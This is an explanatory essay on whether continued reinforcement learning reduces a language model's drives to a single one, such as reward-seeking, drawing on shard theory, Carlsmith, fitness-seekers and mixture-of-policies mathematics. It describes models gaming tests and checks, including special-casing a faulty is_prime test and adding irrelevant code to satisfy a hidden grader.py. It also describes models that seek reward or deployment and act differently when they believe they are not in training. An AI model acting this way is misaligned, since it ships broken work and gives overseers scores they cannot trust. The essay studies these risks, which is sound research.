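# Does continued reinforcement learning reduce a model's several drives to one?

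## What would it mean for training to reduce several drives to one?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment, or token, at a time. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine which token is likely to come next. Developers first set the parameters by training the network to predict huge quantities of existing text (pretraining), then train it further to make it useful. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the parameters change so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader can be a suite of software tests, another AI that reads the answer, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

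A model trained with reinforcement learning may do good work for more than one reason. It may be trying to do what the user asked. It may be pursuing something that usually went along with reward in training, such as passing tests. Or it may be working out what the grader rewards and supplying that, which is called reward-seeking. AI safety researchers disagree about whether continued training strengthens the most rewarded drive until it alone determines the model's behavior, whether several drives survive, and whether reward-seeking is likely to prevail.

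### One round of training

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and it makes a good worked case. At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. For a mathematics problem, a rule compared the final answer with the known solution. For competition programming, the computer ran the code against test cases prepared in advance. (The model also earned reward for laying out its answer in the required format.)

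A program's raw score matters less than how it compares with the others in its group. Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass and score 1, while 12 fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so a passing program is 0.75 above it and a failing one is 0.25 below. DeepSeek's method divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, to get each program's advantage, which is roughly +1.73 for a passing program and −0.58 for a failing one.

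Then the parameters change by a rule called the policy gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as the product of two factors, the direction that makes a given output more likely and a number, called the advantage, for how good that output was. The parameters move to make the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and they move further when the advantage is large. Some recipes, including DeepSeek's, also penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

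DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, sampling about 5.3 million answers, to train the version of the model that used reinforcement learning alone. Over that many answers, a small bias in the scoring has many chances to add up.

If all 16 programs pass, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the scores provide no basis for preferring one program over another.

### What the score leaves out

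DeepSeek used outcome-based training, in which the reward depends on the final result and does not constrain the reasoning that led to it. The model still writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the update covers that text too. These methods usually give every token of an attempt the same advantage. So if one attempt contains the thought "the user will need this to handle empty lists" and another contains "the checker probably tries an empty list", and both lead to programs that pass, training reinforces both thoughts equally.

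Outcome-based training may affect motives, because it makes whatever reasoning tends to come before high scores more common. But when two reasons produce the same program, the program gets the same score either way.

A high score also does not guarantee that the model did the task. Reward hacking means obtaining reward by a route the developers did not intend. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. A model can engage in reward hacking out of habit, with no general interest in reward.

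### What counts as a drive

A drive is a disposition to choose actions to bring about a particular kind of result. Observers infer it from behaviour, especially from what would make the behaviour change. For example, if a model abandons a method as soon as it stops passing tests and switches to whatever method does pass them, the model has a drive towards passing tests.

This follows Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), whose *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI's motivation as something that adds weight to actions expected to bring about some result. Ascribing a motivation in this sense means modeling how inputs lead to outputs, without claiming that the network contains a part that corresponds to the motivation. The definition is broad, and their examples include a motivation for code to have a closing bracket after each opening one.

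*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking more exactly, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition is relative to a kind of input. The same model might follow habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, so whether it is a reward-seeker depends on the tasks.

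None of this settles what happens inside the network. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises the possibility that a model's goals are not cleanly separable from its capabilities, and that a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and patterns of attention implements them. Two drives that look distinct in behaviour might share most of their machinery. When a drive no longer shows in behaviour, its machinery may be gone, or it may be intact but inactive. The difference matters when someone changes the prompt or trains the model again, because intact machinery could then become active.

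A model's motives matter even if it behaves well in training, because people use it in other situations. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, contrasts two models that hack rewards equally often. One has a coherent drive towards reward, so a more capable version of it would have reason to pursue reward in creative new ways, including by manipulating people. The other has a collection of habits tuned to its training tasks, which are unlikely to help it pursue novel strategies competently.

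### A coding model with three drives

Suppose a coding model has three drives: the intended drive to serve the user, a proxy drive to make visible tests pass, and a reward-seeking drive to please the grader. A user asks it for a function, `is_prime`, that reports whether a number is prime.

| Task | Serve the user | Make visible tests pass | Please the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are right, and the grader runs them | Correct function | Correct function | Correct function |
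| One test claims that 7 is not prime, and the grader runs the tests | Correct function, with a warning about the test | Special case: return False for 7 | Special case: return False for 7 |
| Same wrong test, but a file named `grader.py` awards points only for an irrelevant piece of code | Correct function, with a warning about the test | Special case: return False for 7 | Adds the irrelevant code |

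The second task comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. The models were told to put the specification first, so they could pass only by violating it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software projects, and 2.9% of those that were short algorithm problems. On a version of the short problems whose tests contradicted each other, changing the instructions cut its pass rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and report any flawed test. The exact rates are probably out of date, since these are 2025 models, but the large differences show that a few sentences in the prompt can make the same model, on the same kind of task, appear to be driven almost entirely by passing the tests or hardly at all.

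The benchmark cannot show whether a cheating model was trying to pass the tests or to satisfy whoever scores them, so the second row of the table has the same entry in both columns. Distinguishing the two requires something like the third row, which also has a basis in fact. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a transcript, which they describe as cherry-picked, of a model adding unrelated string-parsing code to its program because a hidden `grader.py` checked for it.

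In a training run made up only of tasks like the first, all three drives lead to the same program and the same score, so reward cannot favour one drive over another, however many tasks are added. The model could finish with any combination of the three and still have a perfect record. Neither the grader nor a developer reading the scores could tell which drives it had. Something other than reward therefore determines which ones it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris list some candidates, including habits left over from pretraining and a possible bias towards drives that take fewer parameters to represent.

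Tasks of the second kind break the tie in the wrong direction, because the program that serves the user fails the altered test and loses reward. If developers scored the same task with hidden, correct tests, special-casing would lose reward instead, but serving the user and pleasing a grader the model understands well would still tie. This tie is harder to break, because a model that predicts its grader accurately does as well as an honest one on every task where the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

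### Four ways it could end

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's behaviour as a weighted sum of simpler behaviours, or policies. We can use these weights to describe how much each drive matters. If the weights for our coding model are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, on a given prompt it acts on the first drive 60% of the time, on the second 30% and on the third 10%. The weights always add to 1.

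*Collapse* means that one drive governs the model's behaviour in every context and the others no longer affect it. If that drive is to please the grader, hints about scoring should change the model's behaviour everywhere, including in chat, in code and on tasks unlike any in its training.

A *stable mixture within one context* means that the weights stop changing before any of them reaches 1. Given the same prompt twice, the model may write the correct function once and the special case the next time. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a starting point of this type, a small model that answered each question as "Alice" or as "Bob" with a probability near one half. Whether such a balance survives further training is a separate question. The model's behavior would probably vary in a similar way on new tasks, so a single trial would reveal very little.

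With *division by context*, several drives last because each governs a different kind of situation. Mallen and Shlegeris point to an experimental model from Anthropic that hacks rewards when it codes and behaves well when it chats. Proponents of shard theory, a school of thought about how training shapes values, expect such context-bound influences and call them shards. What the model does on a new task then depends on which familiar situation the task most resembles. The hard cases are tasks that resemble more than one, such as a friendly conversation in which the user pastes in a failing test.

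*Fusion* would produce a new drive. For example, our three might merge into a drive to make work look finished. A model with this drive could do things that none of the three would have led to, such as writing an impressive-looking set of trivial tests for a user who had asked for none. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a related idea, that a model which pursues reward only as a means to another goal might come to pursue reward for its own sake, because training never exercises the other goal and it weakens. That is closer to one drive replacing another than to fusion.

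These outcomes are hard to tell apart in practice. A model might be charming in chat and special-case tests in code. Division by context would explain this, but so would a single drive to please the grader, if the grader for chat is a reward model that scores charm highly and the grader for code is a test suite. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to change what the model believes about both graders. Its behaviour should then change in both settings under collapse, but stay the same in at least one under division.

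### Why narrower outputs are weak evidence

Reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike, but this need not mean that the model has fewer drives. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format: some solutions were programs, others ordinary prose. During reinforcement learning on school-level problems, one of their models switched almost entirely to a single format within its first pass through the questions. When they made the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model ten times stronger, the model still wrote some answers in prose, and its accuracy on a single try was about the same.

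Having one format is different from having one drive, though. In the coding example, any of the three drives could lead a model to write the same Python, so the model could settle on one style of answer and keep all three drives. It could also write in a dozen styles while its only drive is to please the grader.

A count can mislead even when it measures something closer to a way of working. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, forwards from the starting value and backwards from the result, and had it choose between them at random. After outcome-based training, the model used the forward method on puzzles that suited it and the backward method on the rest, and accuracy rose from around 80% to at least 95%. They then varied the mix of puzzles. When nine in ten puzzles suited the forward method, about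 nine in ten answers used it. Someone who looked only at the answers would have seen the backward method's share fall from half to a tenth and might have concluded that the model was losing it, when the model was still using it to solve the puzzles it suited.

The way researchers sample from a model can also make it look as if only one drive remains. Many evaluations run the model at "temperature zero", which means always taking the most likely next token. Barzdukas and colleagues noticed that this exaggerated small imbalances in their Alice-and-Bob model, because a policy that was only slightly ahead on a given question produced every answer to it. A drive with a weight of 0.45 can therefore seem to have disappeared.

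## Why do some expect one dominant drive and others a lasting plurality?

The two sides disagree first about what reward does to a model. Many people think a trained system tries to get reward, much as an employee tries to earn money. If so, further training should make it better at getting reward and less interested in anything else. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejected this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to alter a network. The altered network may end up with any number of drives, and a drive for reward need not be among them.

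### What reward strengthens

Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward over finishing the task when it can't do both. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot has been recognising trash, moving towards it and grabbing it. The press triggers an update that makes the robot more likely to do the same in similar situations. The robot may later learn that the button has this effect. It could then press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would, because it has never been rewarded for pressing the button or thinking about it.

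He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that as a general account of policy gradients and claimed only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The two claims are nearly equivalent for reasoning that a language model writes down, because the written thoughts are themselves outputs. They can differ for computation inside the network that isn't written down, where an update may also change parameters that had little to do with producing the rewarded output.

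One objection is that training selects for models that get reward, so it ought to end with models that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for leaving descendants and did not produce creatures devoted to leaving them. But Carlsmith points out that evolution seems so far to have left people a lot of room to pursue other things, and that much longer selection could conceivably produce creatures that pursue reproductive success more actively. Turner also gives an example that does not depend on evolution, in which an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is always the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The same is true of the coding model on ordinary tasks, where acting on any of its three drives earns the same reward.

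Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but real learners do not meet their conditions. An AI that tried every action at least once, Turner remarks, would quickly kill itself. Value iteration, for example, estimates how good every situation is by repeatedly passing the value of a rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a faraway drug is rewarding enough, its value eventually spreads back to the agent's current situation, and the agent sets off to get it. People, however, can avoid addiction by never taking the drug. Similarly, a robot that never presses its reward button is never reinforced for pressing it.

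This leaves one clear route to reward-seeking, which Turner himself describes. If an agent already makes some decisions because it expects reward, and those decisions lead to reward, training will strengthen that way of deciding. He doubts that an agent early in training would decide this way, and asks why it would think about reward rather than some other fact that goes along with success, such as the colour of the walls.

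This is a good question for a network that starts with no training, but a language model has read a great deal about tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it earns its first reward. Turner says in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse pretrained language models. He also concedes that training on many kinds of task might favour reward-directed thinking, because it could help with both mazes and sonnets, while a habit of turning left at dead ends helps only with mazes. He still expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward only secondarily, because they will have formed other values first.

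His argument therefore depends on how often a model reasons about its grader early in training, and whether the attempts that include this reasoning score better than the rest. The transcript in which a model added irrelevant code to satisfy a hidden `grader.py` shows that such reasoning happens, but not how common it is or whether it came early enough to affect anything else.

### How a shard grows

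Turner and Quintin Pope developed this view of reward into shard theory. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, they treat human values as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds and makes the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, stronger and more general. With enough repetition, the person develops a friendship shard, which strongly influences how they spend a free evening but has very little influence on how they fill in a tax return.

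A shard can also grow by bringing about more of the situations that strengthen it. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner describes a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later she happens to be near some juice, turns, sees it and drinks, so reward strengthens turning towards juice as well. Later still, she starts farther away and wanders until she is near it. Her existing habits then lead her to turn and drink, and reward strengthens the approach too. Each new habit leads her to a place where an older one works, so her reflex comes to look like seeking juice, and she encounters juice more often.

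Turner calls such shards self-chaining, and he thinks prohibitions are not. When an AI that has learned not to kill people refrains from killing, it doesn't create new situations in which refraining earns reward. If he is right, a coding model's drive to make tests pass could grow more elaborate with training, while a rule against special-casing tests would stay as it was. Any intended drive that consists mostly of prohibitions would then be at a disadvantage.

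A drive may stop growing well before it has displaced the others, because reinforcement needs some attempts to go better than others. A baby who always has juice with him has nothing more to learn about finding it. Similarly, when all the programs in a group pass their tests, there are no better attempts to reinforce.

The story also assumes that the learner has some control over the situations it learns from. A baby can crawl towards the juice, but a language model training on a fixed list of questions cannot arrange to receive more coding problems, however strong its drive to pass tests. It has more freedom inside a long task, where it might write new tests and then make them pass. The juice example therefore fits a software agent that works for hours much better than it fits a model that answers mathematics questions from a list.

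### Protecting present values

An agent that can steer its own experience might use that ability to keep the values it has. Turner argues that a robot which cares about clearing trash, and understands its own training, would leave its reward button alone because it would foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer clears trash. He thinks people avoid wireheading (stimulating their own reward systems directly) for much the same reason, since it would make them stop caring about, for instance, their dogs. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* turns this idea into a training plan, with diamonds standing in for any simple, concrete value. Developers would get an AI to value diamonds early on, then preserve that value until the AI is reflective enough to manage its own value drift.

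A cruder protection for an agent's existing drives requires no foresight. *peligrietzer's shortform* notes that reinforcement is gradual, so a single rewarded experiment creates only a weak shard. If the agent's established shards oppose what the new one favours, they will outweigh it. The post proposes a test in a video game that rewards high jumps. Once the agent can jump fairly well, the experimenters would add potions that lower its jumps but multiply its reward. An agent that had come to care about jumping might leave the potions alone even where drinking them would earn more reward.

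This defence works best if threatening rewards are rare and predictable. If ordinary tasks each shift the agent's values slightly, it cannot avoid them all. Repeated sampling also makes the defence harder. In a run as long as DeepSeek's, a trick that appeared in one answer out of a hundred would have come up about 53,000 times. Whenever an answer using the trick outscored the others in its group, training would have made the trick more common. An agent protecting its values would have to avoid it almost without exception.

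Models sometimes avoid learning reward hacks, though probably not on purpose. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without adopting hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. They also describe how a model that happens to be caught and penalised a few times for a crude hack early in training may never discover that a subtler version would have succeeded. Whether early drives last therefore depends partly on exploration, meaning how often the model tries something that its current drives oppose.

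### The pressure towards one general goal

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* starts from much the same view of training, as a long series of small corrections, and discusses where they lead. A wrapper-mind is an agent that uses all its abilities to pursue one fixed goal. The essay concerns greedy optimisation processes, such as gradient-based training, which keep making whatever small change improves the score now.

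Suppose training scores a model on some quantity R. The worse the model does at R, the more training corrects it. In a narrow environment, habits are enough, just as a calculator does its job without any goals. But suppose training moves the model between many very different environments, some of them new to it. Any collection of habits amounts to pursuing some stand-in for R, and in at least one environment pursuing that stand-in will make the model do badly at R, so training will correct it. On this argument, only an agent that explicitly represents R and uses it as its goal could do well everywhere.

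Suppose the coding model has learned to make visible tests pass. That habit fails when the grader uses hidden tests, so the model also learns to think about unusual inputs. That doesn't help when the grader is a person reading a design document, so the model learns to write persuasively. It keeps adding habits like these, and eventually replaces them with the single habit of finding out how its work will be scored and doing what scores well.

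The essay has a separate argument for why the model would drop its other goals. In some training environments, resources are so scarce that any the agent uses for another goal reduce its reward. Training should weaken each competing goal in proportion to how much it distracts from R. The essay claims that training pushes in this direction, but does not predict a perfect wrapper-mind. It accepts shards as a real stage in an agent's development and allows that the process might stop halfway, as it has in humans.

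A commenter on the same page gives the best reply by separating how an agent makes decisions from what it wants. An agent could be a perfect wrapper-mind and pursue something that only correlates with R. If it is clever enough to see that scoring well at R during training serves its own goal, it will score as well as an agent that wants R and receive the same corrections. More varied training would teach such an agent more about what R is without making it care about R.

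The commenter also suspects that the argument is circular. If a capable model does not pursue R, a defender can always say that its training was not varied or long enough. If "enough" means "until the model pursues R", the claim predicts nothing. A model can also escape correction if it stops exploring or breaks out of training.

The essay's author then changed the argument. In a varied enough world, an agent cannot store a habit for every situation, so it must be able to make up new ones on the spot. The author thought whatever makes up the new habits would need authority over the older ones, to override them when circumstances change. The commenter agreed that capable agents need this ability, but saw no need for it to have authority over the older habits. An existing set of shards could use it when something unfamiliar comes up, store the results, and carry on as before.

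By the end, the two positions were closer than their titles suggest. The author now expected training to aim the habit-making ability at an imperfect stand-in for R, and left open whether a single fixed goal or a group of shards would control that ability. This argument strongly supports the emergence of general planning ability, but gives much weaker support for a single drive. It also depends on training environments being varied enough, which may be true of some training runs and not others.

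### Planning shards and reflexes

Shard theorists themselves expect some shards to gain influence at the expense of others. One shard may be little more than a reflex, such as eating a sweet that is within reach. Another may involve planning, as when someone who wants to be healthy walks home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. The reflex then isn't triggered, so reward does not strengthen it, while the planning continues to be rewarded. Self-chaining has a similar effect, since each link that the baby adds makes her pursuit of juice a little more like a plan. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner says that the durability of positive values supports some form of "convergent consequentialism", the idea that agents tend to end up choosing actions for their results.

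This undermines the idea that many habits of about equal strength will last indefinitely, since reflexes should weaken relative to plans. But several plans can coexist, as they do in people who want to be healthy, finish a novel and see their children. The argument also doesn't favour reward-seeking. The planning shard prevails because it can predict what will happen to it, and a shard that planned for the user's benefit would have the same advantage. It might also use its predictions to avoid experiences that would make the model care about reward.

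The planner may also not have fully replaced the reflex, even if it appears to have done so. Reinforcement learning neither rewards nor penalises a reflex that never operates. The reflex could therefore survive unused, unless it is weakened by the pressures developers often add to shrink unneeded machinery, or damaged accidentally by updates meant for other behaviour. Similarly, a person who has avoided sweet shops for years may still buy something when their usual route is closed and they have to walk past one. A language model is less able than this person to avoid what triggers the reflex, because developers choose its training tasks and can include those triggers throughout.

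A capable agent might also settle conflicts between its drives by thinking about them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the effect of reflection and deliberation on an AI's motives as a really important omission from that model. Reflection could unify an AI's drives without further reward, and the resulting goal need not be the one that had earned the most reward.

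### Whether there are separate drives to compete

The account so far, in which shards gain and lose influence, assumes that a network contains something like separate parts, but it may not. Shard theory makes most literal sense if training builds loosely connected circuits that each favour certain actions and compete to determine the output. A network could instead use most of its computation to classify the situation, then produce the one response that fits. Or its parts could be so entangled that each reward slightly changes every behaviour, in which case the network is one big circuit.

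The evidence from looking inside networks is mixed. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers found that later features depend on many earlier ones, which favours the big circuit. For example, detectors for curves feed into detectors for fur, which feed into detectors for dogs. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, researchers have isolated some fairly independent circuits, including one that continues a repeated pattern and one that identifies who receives something in a sentence. But these circuits do small jobs, so finding them does not show that "serve the user" and "please the grader" occupy different parts of a network.

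If drives are just dispositions that show in behaviour, the main question survives this objection, because a single entangled network can still behave like a test-passer in one context and an honest assistant in another. But the objection casts doubt on the reasoning about how drives grow and shrink. We can't safely assume that an unused drive stays as it was, because training on something else could strengthen or destroy it. Nor can we assume that a drive withers from lack of use. If the intended drive and the reward-seeking drive share most of their machinery for understanding what people want, strengthening one may well strengthen the other. To find out whether that happens, researchers would have to intervene on the machinery behind one drive and see how the other changes.

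### Reward as the goal that wins

If training does push a model towards a single drive, that drive might be reward, Carlsmith argues. He calls models with this drive "reward-on-the-episode seekers". They value doing well on some part of the reward process for its own sake, and only within an episode, the period over which training directly pushes them to do well. He grants Turner's main point that reinforcement learning leaves open which goals a model acquires, but he thinks it natural to take reward-seeking especially seriously.

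A model that wants reward and understands its situation will tend to get reward, whatever the task. Developers can expose many other drives through their choice of tasks. If a model that is supposed to help with science has acquired a general curiosity, they can give it tasks on which following its curiosity makes it less helpful, and training will penalise the curiosity. Reward-seeking is much harder to catch this way, because on every training task a reward-seeking model tries to do whatever the grader will reward.

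But the intended drive can also survive most of these tasks. Carlsmith describes a model that is trained to collect gold coins and wants them for their own sake. As long as the grader rewards collecting coins, the model gets high reward without caring about reward. His case for reward-seeking over the intended drive therefore depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model could exploit, such as the faulty test for `is_prime`.

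Carlsmith also considers models with mixed motives, such as a coin collector that wants both reward and gold things in general. The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as coins are the only gold objects. If an episode then offers gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than the coins, the desire for gold leads the model to the cupcakes. The model gets less reward, and that desire will plausibly weaken. He adds that training might favour one motive even when both earn the same reward, for instance because its goal is simpler to represent or takes less reasoning to pursue. This could slowly bring a mixed model closer to having a single motive.

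Yet he considers mixed models fairly plausible, especially if the goals of real models are messy. Much depends on what he calls slack, or how far training tolerates lower reward. Training with little slack resembles a financial firm that fires anyone whose profits fall behind, so motives that reduce reward should disappear. Training with a lot of slack resembles a firm where people need to earn money only now and then, so those motives can last.

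In 2023 Carlsmith tentatively guessed that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning left more slack than pretraining did, meaning more room for drives that don't maximize reward, and that developers could reduce this slack by training for longer on more data. On that view, continued training affects which drives survive. But even training with no slack would not remove the desire for gold if no cupcakes ever appeared in training.

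Reward-seeking may not be a single drive either. One model might be driven towards a high sensor reading, another towards the approval of the person or AI scoring it, and a third towards a high number in a database. Normally these rise together, so the drives would lead to different behaviour only if the model could change one without the others.

### Bundles of motives that earn as much

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also find a wider family of motives plausible. He defines a motive's fitness as how well it causes itself to keep influencing the model's behaviour. A fitness-seeker pursues that influence, or something that very directly produces it, such as reward.

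Another is the return on a single action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts future rewards. Language models commonly receive a single reward at the end of an attempt. Without discounting, the return on every action in the attempt is then that final reward. A model driven only by the return on its current action therefore behaves exactly like one driven by reward for the whole attempt, so training cannot favour either.

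A third possibility is that the model wants developers to deploy it. Such a model would usually seek reward, but it would behave differently in what Mallen calls an honest test, where developers truthfully offer a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, while a model that wanted deployment would refuse because accepting might lead the developers to discard it. If developers then discard the models that accept, they may be selecting for the motive that is harder to detect. Mallen thinks the deployment motive is about as plausible as reward-seeking even before this filtering.

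Several motives can also match a fitness-seeker by working together, in a collection Mallen calls a kludge. For example, a coding model might serve the user in general but also have a specific urge to special-case any faulty visible test. It writes correct code on ordinary tasks and special-cases the faulty tests, so it gets as much reward as a model that wants only to please the grader. If it then encounters a hidden `grader.py` that awards points for something else, it needs another urge to keep up. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the intended drive could remain quite influential in a kludge, with a few lesser motives covering the cases where it would lose reward.

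They give a reason to expect general motives to win anyway. Each time the model enters an unfamiliar environment, it has no specific urge that fits. If it still knows what would score well there, training strengthens whatever general motive made it act on that knowledge. Similarly, a language model learning to predict text can memorise a passage, but general patterns help with many passages and so receive more reinforcement overall.

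The argument for one dominant drive works only if the model keeps meeting unfamiliar kinds of scoring. Mallen and Shlegeris consider it highly plausible that it doesn't. Developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward function, such as test suites and one fixed reward model, and a model could then earn the maximum reward with a separate motive for each. A million coding problems scored by similar tests would add little pressure towards a general drive. How far specialised motives can compete with a general one is partly a matter of calculation, but this requires knowing how many kinds of grader the model meets and how well it recognises them.

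If several motives earn equal reward, a bias towards using fewer parameters would favour using the same goal in every context. Specific habits may be faster, though, because the model can act without working out what the grader will reward. But a model that only sought reward could also rely on fast habits most of the time and override them only when they were about to reduce its reward.

Training could also change a model's beliefs without changing its motives. Suppose a model that wants to help its developers loses reward for refusing to special-case a faulty test. The update might make the model want reward more, or it might make the model believe that developers like special-casing. The model would write the same code in either case, but only the model with the false belief would stop if someone convinced it that the developers disapproved.

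Mallen writes that, in practice, fitness-seekers will probably have other motives too, and that how much these matter depends on whether the model believes it is in training. Some fitness-seekers would always act as though they might be in training, however strong the evidence against it. Others would pursue fitness only to the extent that they believed they were in training, so their other motives would affect their behaviour more once they were confident that training was over. Training should favour the first type, because a model that wrongly concludes it has left training may make less effort and lose reward. But this pressure is weak if nothing in training ever convinces the model that it has been deployed. A model could therefore look like a pure reward-seeker on every training task and still have other drives that would affect what it did for real users.

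## Does reward mathematically favour a single winner?

Both sides of the dispute accept that training strengthens whatever earns more reward, but they disagree about the result. A simple enough version of the process can be solved exactly. In that version, every drive that earns less reward than the best one eventually dies out, though a second-best drive can remain the strongest for a long time. When two drives earn the same reward, the one that started stronger extends its lead. Reward-seeking eventually dominates only if it earns more than every other drive, or if it ties for the most and started stronger than the drives it ties with.

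### The mixture model

Barzdukas and colleagues work out what reward does to the weights in a mixture of drives. Write πᵢ(y|x) for the probability that drive i, acting alone, would give answer y to prompt x. The whole model gives that answer with probability

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y|x)

Training can change the weights but not the πᵢ.

Since the weights have to stay positive and add to 1, it is easier to adjust them indirectly. Each drive gets a number ηᵢ, called its logit, which can take any value, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into weights:

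wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / [exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + … + exp(η_N)]

Adding 0.1 to one logit makes that drive about 10.5% more common relative to each of the others. Language models use the same formula to turn their scores for possible next tokens into probabilities.

Let rᵢ be the average reward that drive i earns over the training tasks. The whole model then earns the weighted average r̄ = w₁r₁ + … + w_Nr_N. The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to how much r̄ would increase if that logit increased slightly. A tiny increase in ηᵢ raises wᵢ by wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) times the increase, and lowers every other weight wⱼ by wᵢwⱼ times the increase. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

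dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The factor in brackets is the drive's advantage. The factor wᵢ appears because the model learns from the answers it gives. If a drive produces only one answer in a thousand, its logit moves slowly, however good those answers are.

The logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ is just ηᵢ − ηⱼ, so one drive's lead over another changes at the rate

d/dt log(wᵢ/wⱼ) = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − wⱼ(rⱼ − r̄)

A drive that earns less can therefore gain on one that earns more, provided it is common enough.

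### How the second-best drive gets ahead

Suppose the coding model's three drives start with weights of 0.70 for serving the user, 0.25 for making visible tests pass, and 0.05 for pleasing the grader. Suppose also that the training tasks contain enough faulty tests and other scoring mistakes that these drives earn rewards of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. The weighted average reward is 0.42 + 0.175 + 0.04 = 0.635.

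| Drive | Weight | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the user | 0.70 | 0.6 | −0.035 | −0.0245 |
| Make visible tests pass | 0.25 | 0.7 | +0.065 | +0.01625 |
| Please the grader | 0.05 | 0.8 | +0.165 | +0.00825 |

Pleasing the grader, the best drive, has about two and a half times the advantage of making tests pass, the second-best. But making tests pass is five times as common, so the logit for making tests pass rises about twice as fast, and at first its lead over pleasing the grader grows.

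Following the equations forward, with the rates above taken per unit of time, gives roughly this history:

| Time | Serve the user | Make visible tests pass | Please the grader | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.635 |
| 42 | 28% | 62% | 10% | 0.68 |
| 78 | 14% | 72% | 14% | 0.70 |
| 133 | 8% | 46% | 46% | 0.74 |
| 207 | 2% | 8% | 90% | 0.79 |

The test-passing drive's lead over the grader-pleasing drive grows from 5:1 to about 6.5:1, then starts to shrink. Its share of behaviour still rises for a while, because it is still taking share from the drive to serve the user. Its share peaks when the other two drives are equally common. The average reward is then 0.7, the same as the test-passing drive earns, so that drive no longer has an advantage.

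This temporary reversal needs at least three drives. With only two, the drive with the higher reward is always above average, so it gains from the start. In the example, the majority drive's low reward pulls the average below the mediocre drive's reward, so the mediocre drive gains for a while.

### What the proof establishes

Barzdukas and colleagues state the general result as a proposition in two parts. It assumes that the rewards are not all equal and that the logits follow the gradient exactly and continuously:

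- **Concentration.** The weight of every drive that earns less than the maximum goes to zero as training continues.
- **Amplification.** If two drives both earn the maximum and one starts with a larger weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps increasing.

The first part follows from earlier work, but their own proof makes both parts easier to see. They replace each logit with vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ), which is large when a drive is weak and close to zero when its logit is very high. These new quantities obey

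dvᵢ/dt = −(rᵢ − r̄)/Z

where Z is the sum of the exponentials in the softmax formula. The drive's own weight has dropped out. Two drives with equal rewards therefore have v values that fall at the same speed, and the difference between them, c, never changes. If drive i is the leader, its lead is

wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ = 1 + c/vᵢ

Both drives receive more reward than average, so vᵢ keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising. When the rewards differ, the gap between the v values moves steadily in favour of the drive with the higher reward. Most of the proof shows that this gap grows without limit, which forces the other drive's weight to zero.

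Suppose the test-passing and grader-pleasing drives both earned 0.8, with the same starting weights as before. The test-passing drive would start with 5 times the weight of the grader-pleasing drive. By the time the weight of serving the user had fallen just below 1%, it would have about 65 times the weight, even though the two drives always earned the same reward.

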